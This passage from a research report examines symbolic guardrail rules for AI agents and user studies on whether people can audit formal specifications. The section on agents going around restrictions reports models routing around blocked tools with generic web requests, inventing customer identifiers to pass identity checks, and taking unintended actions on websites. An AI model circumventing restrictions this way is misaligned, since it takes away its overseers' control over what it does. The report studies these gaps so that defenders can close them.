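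AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a model translates a whole policy document. The system splits the document into individual rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. Examples of these are "act in the customer's best financial interest", a request to redact text instead of blocking it, a ban on transfers during bank holidays, and a limit that applies across several sessions. The model translates the rest. If the compiler finds errors, the model can try again a limited number of times.

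Like the hard critic, the compiler checks grammar and names, and AWS acknowledges that passing these checks doesn't establish that a rule has the intended meaning. The service therefore returns each rule next to the sentence it came from, and the document's owner has to compare them. AWS doesn't report how often the translations are correct.

That comparison can be hard because the effect of one rule can depend on the others. One of AWS's sample sentences forbids a bank's agent to transfer money unless it has verified the caller within the past 15 minutes. It is translated into a "permit" rule that allows transfers after such a verification. This works by itself because Dogwood denies any action that no rule permits. But suppose another sentence in the document produces a rule that permits transfers between a customer's own accounts. That rule would allow such a transfer even if the caller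 were unverified, and no "forbid" rule would stop it. A reviewer who compared each rule only with its own sentence would miss the problem.

Another sample rule blocks transfers once the total for the past 12 hours exceeds $50,000. The translation counts every attempted transfer, including denied ones. If the agent requests $60,000 by mistake, the rule denies that transfer and then every further transfer in the session for 12 hours. Counting only completed transfers, however, can let transfers exceed the cap. InfoQ describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each under a cap of $5,000. The system allows all three because none has finished when it checks the others. The total should include completed and pending transfers but not denied ones.

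The caps also apply only within a session. In *Temporal policies*, AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts a new count. A policy engine, AWS's term for a collection of rules, can contain at most 25 rules of this kind, and none can cover more than the previous 24 hours.

### Automated Reasoning checks

A related AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests a model's written answers instead of its tool calls. A model first translates a policy document into logical formulas. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the underlying method, by Bayless and colleagues, keeps a plain-language version beside each formula. If a chatbot tells a customer that a purchase qualifies for a refund, the system also translates that statement and tests whether it follows from the policy.

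*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that this method exceeded 99% soundness in its developers' benchmarks, with people optionally guiding the translation. This means the system almost never confirms a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. The figure doesn't measure how many correct statements the system confirms, so even a useless system that confirmed nothing would have no false confirmations.

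### Agents that go around a restriction

Even a correct rule may cover only one of several ways to cause the same harm. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This evidence is indirect because Anthropic wasn't testing Cedar rules or anything similar. It does suggest that an agent may look for another route when blocked.

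In the medical replay, one Cedar rule leaves such a route open. It forbids queries for more than 50 records but applies only to four named tools, so an agent that fetches the same records through a generic web request doesn't trigger it. This may be why the rules blocked 94 read-only runs with named tools and only 2 with generic requests. The rule set also begins with a rule that permits everything, which reverses Cedar's default of denying requests, so any tool that the other rules don't mention is allowed.

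Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which agents searched for such routes. A guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The low completion rate seems to contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, whose agents did at least as well with rules. Sah and colleagues used two small open-weight models, which may explain part of the difference. Such models do poorly on these tasks even without a guard, as did the larger Qwen3-32B in tests by Kamath and colleagues.

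A rule about an effect is harder to avoid than a rule about an action. If the database blocks the deletion of customer records, the agent can't delete them through the deletion tool, a script or a web request. Such a rule requires a point that every route to the effect must pass through. A booking agent with eight tools has such a point, but an agent with open access to the internet usually doesn't.

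### Evidence from everyday use

There is almost no independent evidence of how these rules perform in daily work. Hong and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated customers, and Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings from the same benchmark. The AWS documents describe how the products work but give no customer rates of false alarms, misses or incidents. Dantas and colleagues mention one guard in production, Meta's LlamaFirewall, but the result they cite for it comes from a benchmark, and LlamaFirewall relies largely on learned classifiers. Their review also leaves out companies' internal systems, which outsiders know very little about.

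Companies could collect such evidence fairly easily. AgentCore Policy has a mode that, according to AWS, records the rules' decisions without enforcing them. A team could run new rules in this mode for a month and have people label a sample of the calls that the rules would have blocked, to estimate the rules' precision. Each false alarm would also be a counterexample for the next revision. Neither AWS's translation service nor the loop by Mondl and colleagues currently uses such cases. Their models instead revise rules in response to compiler errors or another model's criticism.

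Unsafe calls that the rules allow would be much harder to measure, because they may be too rare to appear in a labelled sample.

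## Studies of whether people can read and check the rules

AWS shows each translated rule next to the sentence it came from, and VeriGuard asks the user to approve its constraints. Both rely on a person to notice when a rule is wrong. Whether people can do that is only part of whether a rule is "human-readable", which can mean that people like the rule, can predict what it does in a given case, or can find its errors.

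AutoSpec's rule about network calls, which makes an exception for package managers, shows the difference. Someone may find the rule clear and sensible, and correctly predict that it allows a script to run a package manager, but still miss that the exception lets an agent install a malicious package. An auditor has to notice this flaw without being prompted.

Researchers who call their rules readable have seldom tested whether people can read them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable. No one except a paper's own authors had tried to interpret its specifications.

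### Ratings of AutoSpec's rules

Ma and colleagues did ask other people. Ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, compared AutoSpec's rules with a language-model classifier in four scenarios. They rated both from 1 to 5:

| | AutoSpec | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how easy the decision is to understand) | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability (how easy the method is to modify) | 4.83 | 2.73 |
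| Trust (confidence in using it in production) | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The practitioners clearly preferred the rules. They favored AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties.

However, the practitioners saw the correct label in every scenario, along with the trace and each method's explanation, so they never had to decide for themselves whether a trace was safe or a rule had judged it correctly. If people already know that a script stole credentials, a rule that blocks it for reading credentials will look clear and trustworthy. The rule would get the same ratings even if it had a serious gap that none of the four scenarios tested.

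To measure how well the practitioners could find errors, Ma and colleagues would have had to hide the labels, put mistakes into some of the rules and count how many the practitioners found. Their credential rule would have made a good test, since it misses the two-step theft it was written to catch. The practitioners also suggested edits to the rules. Running the edited rules on the labelled traces would have shown whether the edits were improvements, but Ma and colleagues report only that the edits were exact and local.

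A user study in *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes program specifications, has a similar limitation. Seventeen graduate students rated how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they rated SpecSyn's about as highly as the reference specifications. The two sets may have been equally good, or the students may have been unable to tell them apart, and the ratings don't show which.

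### Predicting what a rule does

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly and accurately people apply rules. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the results of 367, excluding the others mostly because they did poorly on practice questions. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or decide whether it would still be right if one condition changed.

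| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | no clear effect |

The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think participants slowed down instead of making more mistakes because they had been asked to put accuracy before speed.

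Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions in place. This matters for safety rules because every predicate is a concept defined somewhere else. Moving a complicated condition into a predicate shortens the formula but may make it slower to check. An auditor who already knows what counts as a temporary file would probably lose less time, since the participants had to look up every concept.

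An audit consists largely of "what if" questions, in which one condition changes. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer these than to work out a recommendation, and they usually got more of them wrong.

The order of rules may matter too. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who applied rules from five learning methods. They took less than half as long with the most concise rules as with those from RIPPER. Accuracy was lowest for a list in "else-if" form, where a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Many extracted programs and shields have this form.

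In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) designed a two-task study of policies extracted from neural networks. Participants see states from Atari games and work out which action an extracted policy would choose. They also watch clips of the original and extracted policies and rate how much they trust each. Neither task involves finding faults. The extracted policies use 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a reader can follow every branch of a tree without knowing what its conditions mean in the game.

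*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) avoids the expense of a user study by measuring the time and memory a computer needs to run an extracted policy. It uses these as a proxy for how easily a person could work through the policy. But whether a condition has its own name barely affects a computer's running time, though it made a large difference to Lage and colleagues' participants.

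### Judging whether a specification is safe

Siu and colleagues tested something closer to an audit. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and gave each 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to temporal logic. For example, F[0, 20](x > 5) means that x exceeds 5 at some time between 0 and 20.

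Participants had to decide whether each specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win the game), allowed a losing plan, or was impossible to satisfy. They were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right about most of the valid ones, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. An auditor with the same tendency would approve dangerous rules. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans.

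Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28). Participants who had it also tended to be highly confident, and were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. A team therefore can't tell from an expert's confidence whether a review is reliable.

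In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or a losing one before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

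| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, but the groups had only 13 to 15 people each after exclusions, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The gap between the first and last groups is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +16.

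When a specification allowed a loss, participants who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the specification well enough to follow it but missed the loss it allowed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and looking for a way to do so that the specification would allow. The checker in counterexample-guided synthesis does the same kind of search.

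Both studies tested mostly people without formal training, in a single session with an artificial game. Siu and colleagues caution against applying their figures directly to professional work. Auditors with years of practice may well do better, but real agents have many more ways to fail than a robot on a grid.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from the logic itself. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students and researchers about linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes runs that never end. A later survey, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), added LTLf, the version for runs that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers for five of the groups. The questions varied, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

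| Group | Judging whether a trace fits a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students after four lectures on LTL | – | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL | – | 15% | 28% |
| Students on a course that used LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly from an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners assigned only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |

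One common error concerns "until". The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually, but about half of the students in one class and 9 of 11 in another overlooked this. Ordinary English encourages the mistake. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about these misconceptions, use the example

¬cookie U homework_done

If a child never does the homework and never gets a cookie, most parents would say the child obeyed the rule, but the formula is false.

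The same error could lead a reader to wrongly shorten the payment rule (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay. A reader who thinks "until" already covers runs without an approval will see the second half, G ¬pay, as redundant and may delete it. The shorter rule would count every run without an approval as a violation, even if the agent paid nothing.

The other error concerns "eventually". Asked to write that a red light is on exactly once, many people gave

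F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This means that at some point the light is on and then stays off forever. It doesn't rule out the light going on and off many times before that. A correct version is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

Fourteen people made this mistake in the later survey, including some of the researchers. If "red" stood for a payment, a rule meant to allow exactly one payment would allow any number.

People make additional errors when formulas are interpreted over finite runs. Under LTLf, the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires that whenever the light is red, it is red again two steps later, so no finite run in which the light is ever red can satisfy it. In seven answers, people missed this and wrote only that the run needs at least three steps.

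### Showing cases instead of formulas

In both surveys, people found it harder to write formulas than to describe them. In the later one, they were best at judging single traces, though they still had to read a formula to do so. A tool could remove the need to read the formula by finding a revealing case and asking only whether the behavior is acceptable, as Roy and Huang's learner does with its label-only teacher. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification, and Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases automatically, but neither group has tested whether its suggestion helps.

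A tool could use the known misreadings to choose which cases to show. People often read ¬pay U approve as not requiring an approval, though it does. The tool could construct the formula for that misreading and search for a trace on which the two formulas differ, such as a run with no payment and no approval. If the user calls that run acceptable, the original formula is wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also propose that tools check for such predictable errors.

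This method can't expose an exception that nobody has thought of, and neither can comparing two independently written specifications. The user also has to know the right answer for each case, which may require medical or legal expertise.

Siu and colleagues also suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single one is. This might counteract the tendency to approve whatever is on the screen, but they haven't tested it either.

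### Prose, shorter rules and more reviewers

The evidence that translating a rule back into English helps people check it is poor. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred English text but did not judge it more accurately. Hurley and colleagues left out English versions on purpose, citing older studies by Vinter and Loomes in which readers of specifications in ordinary language relied on rules of thumb instead of logic.

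Translating the formula word for word as "no payment until approval" also leaves it just as easy to misread. A translation that states the consequence, such as "Every run must include an approval, even if the agent pays nothing," might work better, but these experiments didn't test one.

Lage and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the size of rules saves time, but there is little evidence that it prevents mistakes. In the two STL studies, neither the length of a specification nor its depth of nesting significantly predicted accuracy. However, those specifications had between 17 and 97 symbols, and Lage and colleagues' rules had at most ten lines, so the results don't show that people can audit a tree with 1,800 nodes. Ringer and Tokic argue that a policy has to be compact enough for a person to work through, which seems a reasonable minimum even if it isn't sufficient.

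A team could also add reviewers. If three people are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 72% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because when most people misread a rule the same way, a majority of the reviewers often will too.

### What a machine can do with an unreadable rule

Symbolic rules have advantages over neural classifiers even if few people can read them. A solver can search for a case where a rule breaks a requirement, or compare two versions of the rule. A computer can also recheck the proof behind a quartic invariant that most engineers couldn't interpret. Teams can test both rules and classifiers on recorded traces, but it is much harder to prove that a neural network satisfies a requirement on every possible input.

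These advantages also make it sensible to split an audit between a solver and a person. The solver searches for a troubling case, which people do badly, and the person decides whether it is acceptable.

However, someone has to state the question formally for the solver, and the surveys found that people make more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. A language model could write the question instead, but *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models don't reliably capture the intended requirement and have trouble telling a specification that matches it from one that merely matches faulty code.

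Concrete questions avoid much of this problem. To check the refund limit in AWS's example, a manager only has to enter a refund of exactly $500. An engineer can also set up broader questions once, such as a comparison with the previous version, and run them after every change. But if an auditor never thinks to ask what a package manager might install, the solver won't report it.
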